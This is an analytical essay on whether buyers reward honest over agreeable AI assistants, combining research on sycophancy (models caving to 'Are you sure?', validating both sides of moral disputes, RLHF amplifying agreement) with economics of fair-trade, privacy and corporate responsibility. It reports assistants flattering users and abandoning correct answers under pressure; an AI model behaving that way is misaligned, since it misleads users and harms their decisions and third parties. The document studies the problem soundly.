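# Will users pay for honest rather than agreeable AI assistants?

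## What does a buyer get from an honest assistant?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to check calculations, get comments on a draft, and talk over money, work and family. Users often already have an answer in mind, and assistants tend to drift towards it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user beyond what the evidence warrants. An honest assistant says what its evidence supports even when the user would prefer another answer, and it can do so without being blunt or cold.

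Sycophancy in AI assistants became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people excessively. Companies can reduce sycophancy to some degree. Whether they will depends partly on whether buyers reward them for it, which depends on what buyers get for their money.

### Forms of sycophancy

The most obvious form of sycophancy changes the substance of an answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it, which cut accuracy by as much as 27%.

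LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT research group that distinguishes numerical sycophancy, which shifts an estimate toward what the user expects, from verbal sycophancy, the flattery and reassurance that make an answer pleasant whether or not it is right. Suppose a homeowner expects a house to sell for $400,000, but comparable sales point to $350,000. An assistant that answers $380,000 is numerically sycophantic, while one that answers $350,000 and says the owner has a superb eye for property is only verbally sycophantic. The MIT researchers doubt that verbal sycophancy is always harmful, because a nervous new employee may absorb advice better with some encouragement, though an experienced manager may want only the facts.

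In a third form the assistant affirms what the user has done. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster, two years into a relationship, had been pretending to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not at fault and seemed to have a genuine wish to understand the relationship. No fact exists to check such a reply against, so the researchers built a test around consistency. They took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster, had a model rewrite each from the other party's point of view, and put both versions to 11 models. In 48% of cases the models cleared both parties. Somebody with a settled moral view, whatever it was, would have cleared one. (The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may be different now.)

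Users are often right, so an assistant isn't necessarily at fault for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "sycophancy" for agreement when the context calls for correction or resistance. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes sycophancy from error, because an assistant can invent a fact without pleasing anyone or please a user with facts that are all true. A human flatterer, the paper adds, wants something from the listener, whereas an assistant's sycophancy comes from its training data, its training objectives and its makers' design choices.

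Researchers agree more that sycophancy is a problem than on which behaviours count as sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers, and 94.3% of them called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. They also rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Giving way on a user's beliefs, however subtly, scored a little above 1 on average, and open flattery of the user scored about the same. A deferential tone or softened criticism scored 0.14, which is close to neutral.

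Ye and colleagues note that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on another test, ELEPHANT. A company can therefore truthfully tell buyers that it has reduced one form of sycophancy when another form hasn't changed.

### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good replies, and then commonly on people's judgements of its replies. Sharma and colleagues gave the classic account of how that last stage can go wrong. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices and uses it to score replies. The company then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, agreement raises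 a reply's score. In 15,000 such choices, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply won, although truthfulness helped as well. No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6%.

Even a slight preference among raters for agreeing replies can still have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. As an invented example, suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, and that before RLHF the model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies.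 The standard formula for turning choices into scores gives agreeing replies an advantage of ln(55/45), about 0.2. At β = 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of (55/45)^5, or about 2.7, and the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 54%. A model that almost never endorsed the false belief before RLHF would barely change.

How strongly raters prefer agreeable replies is disputed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, analyzed three large collections of human choices between replies. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. The second collection, Chatbot Arena, is probably the most relevant to a seller, because it records the votes of real users on an open website. There the gap reached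 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For the same kind of claim in the third collection, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, raters favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, and preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. However, 88.7% of the specialists Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed preference training, and the three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. If the finding holds more widely, agreeable assistants are in good part a by-product of the data developers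 chose, and a company could choose different data without overriding anything its users had asked for.

### Who the customer is

The person typing is often not the person paying, and companies have several sources of income that pull in somewhat different directions.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, books the cost of free users' computing under sales and marketing, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. The company needs free users to form a habit and later subscribe or persuade an employer to buy.

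When advertising funds an assistant, the customer is the advertiser, who wants attention and sales. The advertiser cares about the quality of the user's later decisions only to the extent that it keeps the user coming back. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 2026, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The company's total annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

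Only subscribers both use the assistant and pay for it. A flat monthly fee brings in the same money whether the month's advice was good or bad, so the company depends on renewals. Subscribers decide whether to renew based on how the conversations felt and any consequences of the advice that have appeared by then.

Most of the money comes from business contracts, in which an employer pays for an assistant that its employees use. Business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took $13.06 billion from customers who pay by usage and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. The subscription figure includes company plans, so individuals supplied less than a fifth of the total. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million a year or more (Fried, 2026, *Inside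 Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Coding accounts for much of the heaviest use. Users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who do no coding average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

An employer who pays for software has good reason to want an assistant that reports bugs instead of praising the code, and can often check for bugs by running the code. That should favour assistants that are honest about the quality of work. But the employer has little stake in what the assistant tells an employee about personal matters, such as a divorce.

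### Now, later and other people

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for a product or one of its features. For honesty, it has three parts: better decisions later, some displeasure now, and different effects on other people. Ye and colleagues cite experiments on all three, in which sycophantic assistants left people more overconfident and worse at tasks, validation made the conversation more enjoyable, and sycophantic advice changed how people judged and treated others.

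A user might spend a month discussing a plan to quit a job and open a café, and the quarrels the plan has caused at home. Compared with an agreeable assistant, an honest one might lead to better decisions worth $12 to the user, such as choosing a smaller lease, but cause $5 worth of annoyance. It might also spare the user's partner $4 worth of grief by telling the user that the partner has a point. Honesty would then be worth $7 to the user and $11 to the household.

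Users may not give full weight to later benefits or to the partner's interests. If a user gives later benefits a weight of w and the partner's interests a weight of a, the most this user would pay for honesty is 12w − 5 + 4a dollars a month.

| Weight on later benefits (w) | Weight on the partner (a) | Most the user would pay for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $7 |
| 1/2 | 0 | $1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −$1 |
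| 1/3 | 1/2 | $1 |

The user in the third row picks the agreeable assistant even when both cost the same, and loses $7 of real value as a result. With no weight on the partner, the tipping point is w = 5/12, or about 0.42.

Impatience is one reason for a low w, and doubt is another. Honest advice is largely a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. For example, someone who takes the smaller lease never learns how the larger café would have done. A user who cannot tell whether the benefit exists will reasonably give it less weight.

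The example also shows why surveys and sales figures can disagree. On a calm afternoon, the third user may weigh everything properly and answer that honesty is worth $7. That is a stated preference, which is what people say they want when nothing is at stake. When the same user chooses the agreeable assistant during a bad week, the choice shows a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what people actually do. Economists usually trust revealed preferences more, but this one may reflect only how little weight the user gave to later benefits at that moment.

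The $5 of annoyance is not fixed either. If a kinder tone cut it to $3 without changing the substance, the third user would switch to the honest assistant. Whether developers can do this is uncertain. Ye and colleagues cite one team that found that agreement and praise are separable inside models and can be adjusted independently, and another that found that training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic.

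The partner's $4 is an externality, a benefit to someone other than the buyer or seller. A user pays for it only out of concern for the partner, as in the last row of the table. People buy fair-trade coffee out of similar concern, since the extra money is meant for the grower and the coffee is much the same. Honesty in an assistant is more like accuracy in a bathroom scale. It is a quality feature that serves the buyer even when the reading is unwelcome, though honesty also has an ethical side.

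The size of the ethical part depends on the use. It is small when someone wants a spreadsheet checked and large when someone wants a judgment about their spouse. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The relationship conversations are also the ones in which someone other than the customer has the most to lose.

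## How much more do shoppers pay for ethical products?

Companies have marketed coffee, clothes and cleaning products as ethical for decades, so researchers have been able to study whether shoppers reward good conduct. Most people say they would pay extra for goods made in decent conditions, yet such goods remain a small part of what shops sell. Researchers call this mismatch the attitude-behaviour gap. Surveys could likewise overstate how many users would pay for honest AI assistants. Whether they do depends on what causes the gap, because some possible causes matter less when a product mainly benefits its buyer.

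### What people say they would pay

In 2014 Tully and Winer pooled more than 80 papers on willingness to pay for socially responsible products. The average premium was about 17%, and about 60% of respondents would pay some premium. Respondents offered more when the product helped people, such as workers, than when it helped the environment.

Individual surveys can give much higher figures. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira cite a 1999 poll in which 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified sweatshop-free. They also cite a 2006 survey of US coffee buyers in which more than three-quarters said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, about 16% of the average price at the time, and more than half said they would pay an extra dollar.

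Researchers estimate how much more shoppers would pay in two ways. They can ask people directly for the most they would pay, or they can have people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features, then infer the value of each feature from the choices. If adding a fair-trade label to a coffee increases how often people choose it as much as a one-dollar price cut would, the label is worth a dollar to them. Surveys using either method usually don't require anyone to buy anything.

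Hypothetical bias is the amount by which stated willingness to pay exceeds what people pay with real money. Measuring it requires both figures for the same product. To get the real figure, researchers often ask a participant to name the most she would pay for a bag of coffee, and then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the coffee at the drawn price. Otherwise, she goes without. She does best to name the amount the coffee is worth to her. If that is $9 and she says $12, she may have to buy it at $11, and if she says $6, she may miss the chance to buy it at $7.

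Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, collected 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they would really pay. They divided the average stated amount by the average real amount in each comparison and pooled the ratios, adjusting for comparisons that shared participants. People overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. For everyday goods, the paper's model predicts an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect ones. For specialty goods, which take more effort to judge, it predicts 28% and 40%. Many researchers had expected the indirect method, in which people choose between products, to be more accurate because it resembles shopping.

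Other estimates are higher. In a meta-analysis co-led by Wuyang Hu of Ohio State University, people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. Part of the difference between the estimates may come from the goods covered. Schmidt and Bijmolt left out public goods such as cleaner air, which no one can buy for themselves alone.

Cutting the 17% premium by a fifth wouldn't reliably correct it for hypothetical bias, because a premium is the difference between two prices and shoppers may overstate both. Suppose a shopper would actually pay $10 for ordinary coffee and $11 for fair-trade coffee, a premium of 10%. If she overstates both prices by 21%, she says $12.10 and $13.31, and the premium is still 10%. If she overstates only the fair-trade price, she says $10 and $13.31, and the premium looks like 33%. How inflated the 17% figure is therefore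 depends on whether people exaggerate more about ethical products than ordinary ones, and the best way to find out is to observe what they buy.

### What they pay in shops

Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 26 stores of a US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling fair-trade coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both sold loose from bins. For four weeks, half the stores had a fair-trade label on the bins, while the other half had a label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name, since any label may attract some shoppers. The stores then switched labels for another four weeks, so the researchers could compare each store's sales under both labels. The fair-trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%.

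In the second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 in half the stores. A sign there read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!", so that shoppers would connect the extra dollar with the farmers rather than with better beans. The other stores kept the usual prices and a plain fair-trade sign, and the two groups again switched halfway through. Sales of the French Roast barely changed (up 2%), but sales of the blend fell by 30%.

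In the chain's earlier promotions, a 1% price cut on one of these coffees raised its sales by about 4%. At that rate, the 8% price rise on the French Roast would have reduced its sales by about a third. The link to fair trade seems to have prevented that loss, but to have done almost nothing for the blend. However, shoppers may respond differently to price increases than to cuts, and the French Roast estimate is imprecise because its 90% confidence interval includes a fall of about 13%.

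When prices stayed the same, the label had, if anything, raised sales of the blend more than sales of the French Roast (13% against 8%). The blend's buyers apparently liked fair trade enough to choose it at no extra cost, but many would not pay an extra dollar for it. Across the two coffees, the effects of the price rise on the store's takings roughly cancel out. At the average weekly volumes that Hainmueller and colleagues give, a store's combined sales would fall from about 26 pounds to 24, and its takings would stay at about $305. Whether the seller makes more profit then depends on its costs and its rivals.

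Before the experiments, the chain charged no more for fair-trade coffee than for other coffee, which Hainmueller and colleagues note is common among large US retailers. Certification can add so little to the cost of a bag that the seller absorbs it. A seller can therefore keep stocking an ethical product for buyers who prefer it at the same price, even if few would pay more for it.

Results for clothing are more mixed. *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) reports an experiment in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores, a difficult setting because most customers there are looking for bargains. For four weeks in 2010, a third of the stores displayed signs about fair and safe working conditions beside three new products. Another third displayed signs about fashion, and the rest had no signs. Prices were the same everywhere. The working-conditions sign raised sales of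 a $130 women's linen suit by 14%, but had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 T-shirts. With three products tested, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the suit's about one time in six.

A larger pair of experiments makes the suit result a little easier to believe. Hainmueller and Hiscox worked with Gap, which owns Banana Republic, to label jeans with information about a programme to reduce water pollution from denim laundries. Sales to women rose by 8% in the 419 ordinary stores. Sales to men and sales in the 155 outlet stores did not noticeably change.

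*Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2024) reports an experiment on carbon offsets, which are payments to cut or absorb emissions elsewhere. The experiment took place at an online supermarket, with a sample of 255,000. The supermarket subsidised the price of an offset for some customers and matched the offset's effect on emissions for others. For example, suppose an offset costs €1 and cancels 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A half-price subsidy cancels 10 kilograms for 50 cents, while a match cancels 20 kilograms for €1, so both halve the cost per kilogram. Customers who cared about the carbon should have responded to both offers, but customers in the experiment responded only to the lower price.

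Rodemeier therefore puts customers' willingness to pay for the carbon itself at zero. This rose to €16 a tonne when the supermarket told them it was contributing to the cost. In an accompanying survey, people said they would pay €238 a tonne, about 15 times the €16 figure. Customers still bought offsets, which fits what economists call warm glow, the satisfaction of having done something good, whatever its effect. In the 2024 version, Rodemeier adds that customers who had repeatedly seen offsets of different sizes became slightly sensitive to size, so inexperience partly explains their earlier insensitivity.

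Fair trade products can give buyers a warm glow, but few people will feel virtuous about buying an accurate assistant for themselves. Sellers of honest assistants therefore have to rely mostly on buyers' own interest in good advice.

### Is the ethical consumer a myth?

In *The Myth of the Ethical Consumer* (2010), Devinney, Auger and Eckhardt argue that the ethical consumer is largely an artefact of surveys. Someone answering a survey can say they would pay more for a shirt made without child labour without comparing it to other shirts or spending any money. When researchers make people trade social features against price and function, most give up little for the social features. If they are right, companies that plan around survey answers will sell less than they expect, and better labels won't reveal a large hidden demand for ethical products.

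Sales figures seem to support them. Hainmueller and colleagues put US sales of fair-trade goods in 2011 at about $1.4 billion, less than $5 a person. Products with sustainability labels had a market share of only 16% in a study of nearly 900,000 grocery and beauty purchases, according to a Stockholm School of Economics summary, despite high consumer interest in sustainability. But market share also depends on what sellers stock and how they price it, so a small market doesn't prove that demand is small. Hainmueller and Hiscox make this point about fair labour standards, and it is the main reason for running experiments in shops.

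The coffee experiment is the best evidence against Devinney and colleagues' argument. Shoppers were spending their own money, with no interviewer to impress, and they bought more of the coffee when it carried the label. Some kept buying it when the price rose. Sales rose 10% with the label, so it accounted for about one in eleven sales of the labelled coffee. Ethical consumers therefore exist, at least for coffee, but they are much rarer than the surveys suggest.

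It is harder to say whether shoppers would pay the larger premiums in surveys, such as the 25% in the sweatshop poll, because the best field experiment tested only 8% and 9%. In an earlier New York store test, Hiscox and Smyth put a fair-labour label on towels and candles and raised their prices by 10–20%, and sales rose by 16–33%. However, Hainmueller and colleagues, who include Hiscox, say that the design could not separate the label's effect from other differences between the products or the weeks. Shoppers may also have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

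According to *Does It Pay To Be Good?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, customers pay a premium for ethically produced goods but demand a larger discount from companies they see as unethical. If the same is true of AI companies, a reputation for flattery would lower what customers will pay by more than a reputation for honesty would raise it.

### Why people don't buy what they say they want

In an old experiment with socks, price was only part of the reason shoppers passed over the ethical product. Hainmueller and Hiscox describe how Kimeldorf and colleagues put two identical groups of athletic socks on sale in a Michigan department store and labelled one group as made under good working conditions. About 25% of customers bought the labelled socks when they cost more, and only 43% did when both groups cost the same. More than half of the customers therefore didn't take the labelled pair even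 at the same price, although anyone who noticed the label, believed it and cared even slightly had a reason to.

The clearest test of price is the coffee experiment, in which raising the blend's price by one dollar cut its sales by 30%. It isn't clear that the shoppers who stopped buying were poorer, because Hainmueller and colleagues got inconclusive results when they split the stores by local income. Those shoppers may just choose coffee by its price. Price should deter buyers less when the extra money buys something for themselves.

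Survey respondents may overstate what they would pay for ethical products to please the interviewer, since supporting fair wages in a survey costs nothing and opposing them is awkward. The supermarket and clothing researchers both treat this as a likely source of bias, but neither experiment tests it. Hu's meta-analysis, which compares ways of making survey answers more realistic, offers some indirect evidence. Asking people afterwards how certain they were reduced the difference between stated and real spending by 99%, and stressing that their answers would have consequences reduced it by 95%. Someone who wants to look good can also claim to be certain, so these results suggest that much of the exaggeration comes from people who are unsure or haven't thought hard. The desire to please and the lack of thought should both affect surveys about honest assistants, since few people have considered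 how much they would pay each month for honesty, and even fewer will tell a researcher that they enjoy flattery.

Shoppers may distrust claims about fair working conditions because they can't verify them even after buying, and a company with poor conditions can print the same sign as a company with good ones. Independent certification is the usual remedy. The signs in the Banana Republic stores were Gap's own statements, without independent certification, and Hainmueller and Hiscox expected suspicious customers to give them less weight. The certified coffee did better than most of the clothes, which is consistent with distrust, but coffee and clothes differ in many other ways. Neither experiment tested this directly by showing shoppers the same claim with and without an independent seal. Distrust should apply just as much to honest assistants, because honest advice is also hard to verify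 and every AI company can say that its assistant is honest.

**Habit and inattention.** People buy groceries quickly and often. Canadian Grocer argues that in these routine purchases, shoppers use price as the easiest shortcut and set other values aside. This is plausible, but the field experiments provide little evidence about it. To isolate habit, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after something disrupted their routine, and the grocery chain in the coffee experiment kept no records of individual customers.

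ETH Zürich researchers have registered a field experiment with a Swiss retailer, *Information frictions and sustainable purchase behavior*, due to end in May 2027. It will use a sustainability grade from A+ to E− to distinguish three obstacles to buying sustainable products. Shoppers may not think about sustainability, or may find the information too hard to look up or to understand. These obstacles don't depend on who benefits from the product, so they could also reduce demand for honest assistants. Habit may be an even bigger obstacle for assistants, since a subscription usually renews unless the user cancels it.

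**Avoiding unwelcome information.** Some people prefer not to know certain facts because they would act on them if they did. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed this with a game in which one student chose how much money they and a second, anonymous student would receive. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the other student $1, while option B gave each of them $5. About three-quarters of choosers took the fair option, B.

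The researchers then hid part of the information. Choosers still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but they did not know whether the other student's payments were as before or reversed, with $5 from A and $1 from B. They could find out for free by clicking a button. More than two in five never clicked. Among choosers whose hidden payments were the same as in the first version, fewer than two in five took B. There were only a few dozen choosers in all, but the drop is large. Not knowing let people keep the extra dollar without having to think of themselves as selfish.

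Ehrich and Irwin (2005) let people ask for information about products such as desks, including whether the wood came from endangered rainforest. People asked for the ethical information much less often than they used it when the researchers provided it. Even people who cared about the issue avoided asking, partly because a bad answer would upset them. A company that looks only at what its customers ask about will therefore underestimate how much they care.

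This cause is the most worrying one for honest assistants, because the unwelcome information is part of what the customer is paying for. A coffee buyer has to face unwelcome facts only about other people's working conditions, and can do so once, at the shelf. However, users of an assistant have a stronger reason to look than the students did, since avoiding a hard truth about their own plans mainly hurts them.

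### The case of privacy

Privacy is a closer comparison to AI honesty than fair trade is, because the buyer gets much of the benefit and can rarely verify that a company has kept its promises. Privacy also has an attitude-behaviour gap, known as the privacy paradox. People say privacy matters a great deal to them and then give their data away for very little.

In 2014, a student project offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked the students who signed up to give their closest friends' email addresses, and offered half of the students a free pizza to share with those friends. Students could protect their friends by entering invalid addresses. Those offered pizza did so much less often, whether or not they had said privacy was important to them.

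Small obstacles and reassurances also affected students' choices. Students had to choose a digital wallet for the bitcoin, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy, but many picked one that happened to be near the top of the list. When the researchers added a reassuring but irrelevant message about encryption, students took less care to protect their privacy. This suggests that reassurance can satisfy part of the demand for actual privacy, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell honesty.

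Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti (2011) got a much more encouraging result. Participants used their own payment cards to buy batteries and a sex toy online, through a search engine that listed each shop's price. Some also saw a simple rating of each shop's privacy policy beside the price. They were more likely to buy from shops with better ratings, and paid about 60 cents extra on purchases of around $15, or roughly 4%. Participants who didn't see the ratings tended to buy from the cheapest shop.

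The two experiments are compatible. The MIT students were mostly giving away their friends' privacy, so the pizza result partly reflects the fact that other people bore the harm, whereas Tsai and colleagues' shoppers were protecting their own privacy. The students also had to work out what was at stake, while the shoppers could compare privacy ratings when they chose. Both differences suggest that the shopping experiment is the better guide to whether users will pay for honest assistants, if someone can produce an honesty rating that buyers understand and trust.

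Even so, 4% is a small premium, and the shoppers had an easier decision than an assistant's users do. They chose a shop once, and the more private shop was no less pleasant to buy from. Subscribers to an honest assistant have to put up with its unwelcome answers for as long as they subscribe.

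## When does competition reward companies for good conduct?

Even a 4% premium can make good conduct profitable if the conduct costs less than that. Whether a company can charge the premium depends on its rivals as well as its customers. Economists mostly study this problem as corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means doing more to benefit others than the law requires. They usually have in mind pollution or low wages, which harm people other than the buyer, so only some of their results apply to honest assistants.

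### Ethical products for the buyers who want them

*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market in which many companies can make the same basic product. Each company can also use part of its price to fund a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, no matter who paid. For example, a coffee company might help protect a forest. Price competition leads some companies to sell plain coffee at cost and others to charge more by exactly the amount they spend on the forest. Customers who care about the forest buy the forest coffee, and the others are no worse off. This happens even if companies care only about profit and the customers who care about the forest are a minority.

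However, the forest gets too little money. Suppose 1,000 customers care about it, and each would gain one cent from every extra dollar spent on it. Each extra dollar would then bring them $10 in total, but nobody will pay a dollar to gain a cent. More generally, let f(g) be the dollar value that each caring customer gets from total forest spending of g. Spending in the market stops where f′(g) = 1, while the best amount for n caring customers is where n × f′(g) = 1. If f is logarithmic, the best amount is n times what the market provides. Warm glow helps somewhat, because it gives each buyer a private reason to pay.

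A company can't fix this by raising its own standard, because a rival could spend a little less on the forest and charge a little less. Each caring customer would switch, since one purchase barely affects the total. Besley and Ghatak show that a higher standard for all the ethical companies could leave everyone better off, which is one argument for industry agreements. Bagnoli and Watts (2003), in *Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers*, also find that companies usually provide too little of the public good, though sometimes too much. They provide less when the market for the ordinary product is more competitive.

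Price changes also partly offset buyers' efforts to do good. If one driver buys less petrol to protect the climate, the price falls very slightly and other drivers buy a little more. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) show that this weakens the motive to cut back, so even consumers who give full weight to the harm they cause buy too much.

Most of this favors honest assistants. Users who want honest advice have to buy it themselves, because a stranger's payment doesn't get it for them. In the earlier café example, the user received $7 of the $11 monthly benefit, and free-riding doesn't reduce that $7.

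### Promises that customers can't check

So far the companies have kept their promises. Besley and Ghatak also consider a company that can charge the ethical price, skip the ethical spending and hope nobody notices. If customers catch it, they never pay the premium again. The company therefore stays honest only if the premium earns it enough profit to be worth protecting. The condition is

premium ≥ cost of good conduct × (1 − β + qβ) / (qβ)

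where q is the chance of being caught in any one period and β is how much the company values next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose good conduct costs $2 per customer a month and β is 0.99.

| Chance of being caught each month | Premium needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2.04 |
| 5% | $2.40 |
| 0.5% | $6.04 |

In the middle row, the company makes 40 cents a month on each customer, and that stream of profits is worth about $40. Cheating saves $2 now but carries a one in twenty chance of losing the $40. That is an expected loss of about $2, just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

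Honest advice is hard to verify, so personal advice probably fits the bottom row best, and computer code the top row. A company that wants to charge for honesty has a reason to make cheating easier to detect, and Besley and Ghatak suggest inviting outside inspectors or paying for certification. They add that this reason disappears if new competitors can enter so easily that the extra profit never lasts.

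### Why companies behave well

Selling to customers who care is only one motive for corporate social responsibility (CSR). *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) describes three kinds of motive. Some CSR is good long-term business that short-sighted managers would otherwise neglect. A company may also do good on behalf of customers, employees or investors, who accept higher prices, lower wages or lower returns in exchange. Finally, managers and directors may spend shareholders' money on causes they favor themselves.

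All three could apply to honesty. A company might give up some enjoyable conversations now to keep users who would later regret bad advice, researchers might accept less pay to work on an assistant they are proud of, and a founder might simply dislike flattery. Only the founder's dislike of flattery necessarily reduces profit, so competition threatens it most.

Some companies also improve their conduct to head off activists' campaigns and boycotts, which Baron (2001) analyzes as "private politics." A few determined critics can sometimes move a company this way even if most of its customers never think about the issue. But critics need evidence of bad conduct, and a flattering answer in a private conversation is harder to document than an oil spill.

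### Do markets make people less moral?

Many people worry that competition weakens companies' scruples. In the best-known experiment on this, Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), 124 people chose alone between taking €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed, and 46% took the money. Others were paired as buyer and seller and bargained for ten rounds over how to split €20, knowing that any deal meant a mouse died. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less at least once.

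Falk said in a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that people in markets with many buyers and sellers can tell themselves that "someone else will" trade if they don't. That can't explain the result for pairs, since either person could save the mouse by refusing a deal. But the excuse seems to have a strong effect where it applies. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) describes a later experiment in which a mouse survived only if all eight members of a group gave up €10. Many more people kept the money than when the decision was theirs alone.

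A more basic problem with the comparison in the 2013 experiment is that people who decided alone did so once, while the bargainers had ten chances to give in. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repeated chances. Their participants chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation that would pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

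| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top left and the bottom right matches the original result almost exactly. But bargaining made no difference in a single round, and the difference over ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition explains most of the original result, partly because the researchers counted anyone who gave in even once in ten rounds as having given in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57% in both settings. AI companies also face the choice repeatedly, with every model they release, and one lapse may be enough to teach users to expect flattery.

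In the single round, 38% of those who decided for their pair and 44% of those who bargained refused every sum up to 20 francs. A large minority, both inside and outside the market, therefore gave up real money to avoid harming a stranger.

An earlier experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) is closer to a real product market. Sellers set a price and chose between a cheap production method that harmed a third party and a more expensive one that didn't. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, buyers and sellers showed no less concern for the third party when competition increased. However, buyers showed less concern than people making similar choices outside a market, so markets may still reduce concern for others. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that giving consumers higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases.

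All these results may depend heavily on experimental design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested this with about 18,000 participants and 45 designs, chosen at random from 95 that research teams had submitted. Competition made behavior slightly less moral on average, but the effect varied a lot between designs. I don't expect any single laboratory game to predict what AI companies will do.

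### When customers prefer worse conduct

Sycophancy differs from most CSR problems in that customers may like the bad conduct. In Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis, customers may reward a company for behaving worse because they gain at someone else's expense, because they give too much weight to the present (as when a patient wants opioids), or because the company has misled them. A user who enjoys flattery could fit any of these, and the café owner who wants to hear that the partner is wrong might fit all three.

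One would expect more competition to make such a company behave worse, since customers can leave more easily. Dewatripont and Tirole show that there is an opposing effect. Competition also lowers prices, so the company makes less from each customer and has less to lose by offending one. Under certain conditions the two effects cancel out exactly, and the company improves its conduct up to the point where

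αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here a is how well the company behaves, and α is how much its owners care about the good this does. W′(a) is the good done by a slight improvement in conduct, c′(a) is the cost of that improvement, and φ′(a) is the price cut customers need to accept it. The last three are amounts per unit sold, and the formula does not include the strength of competition.

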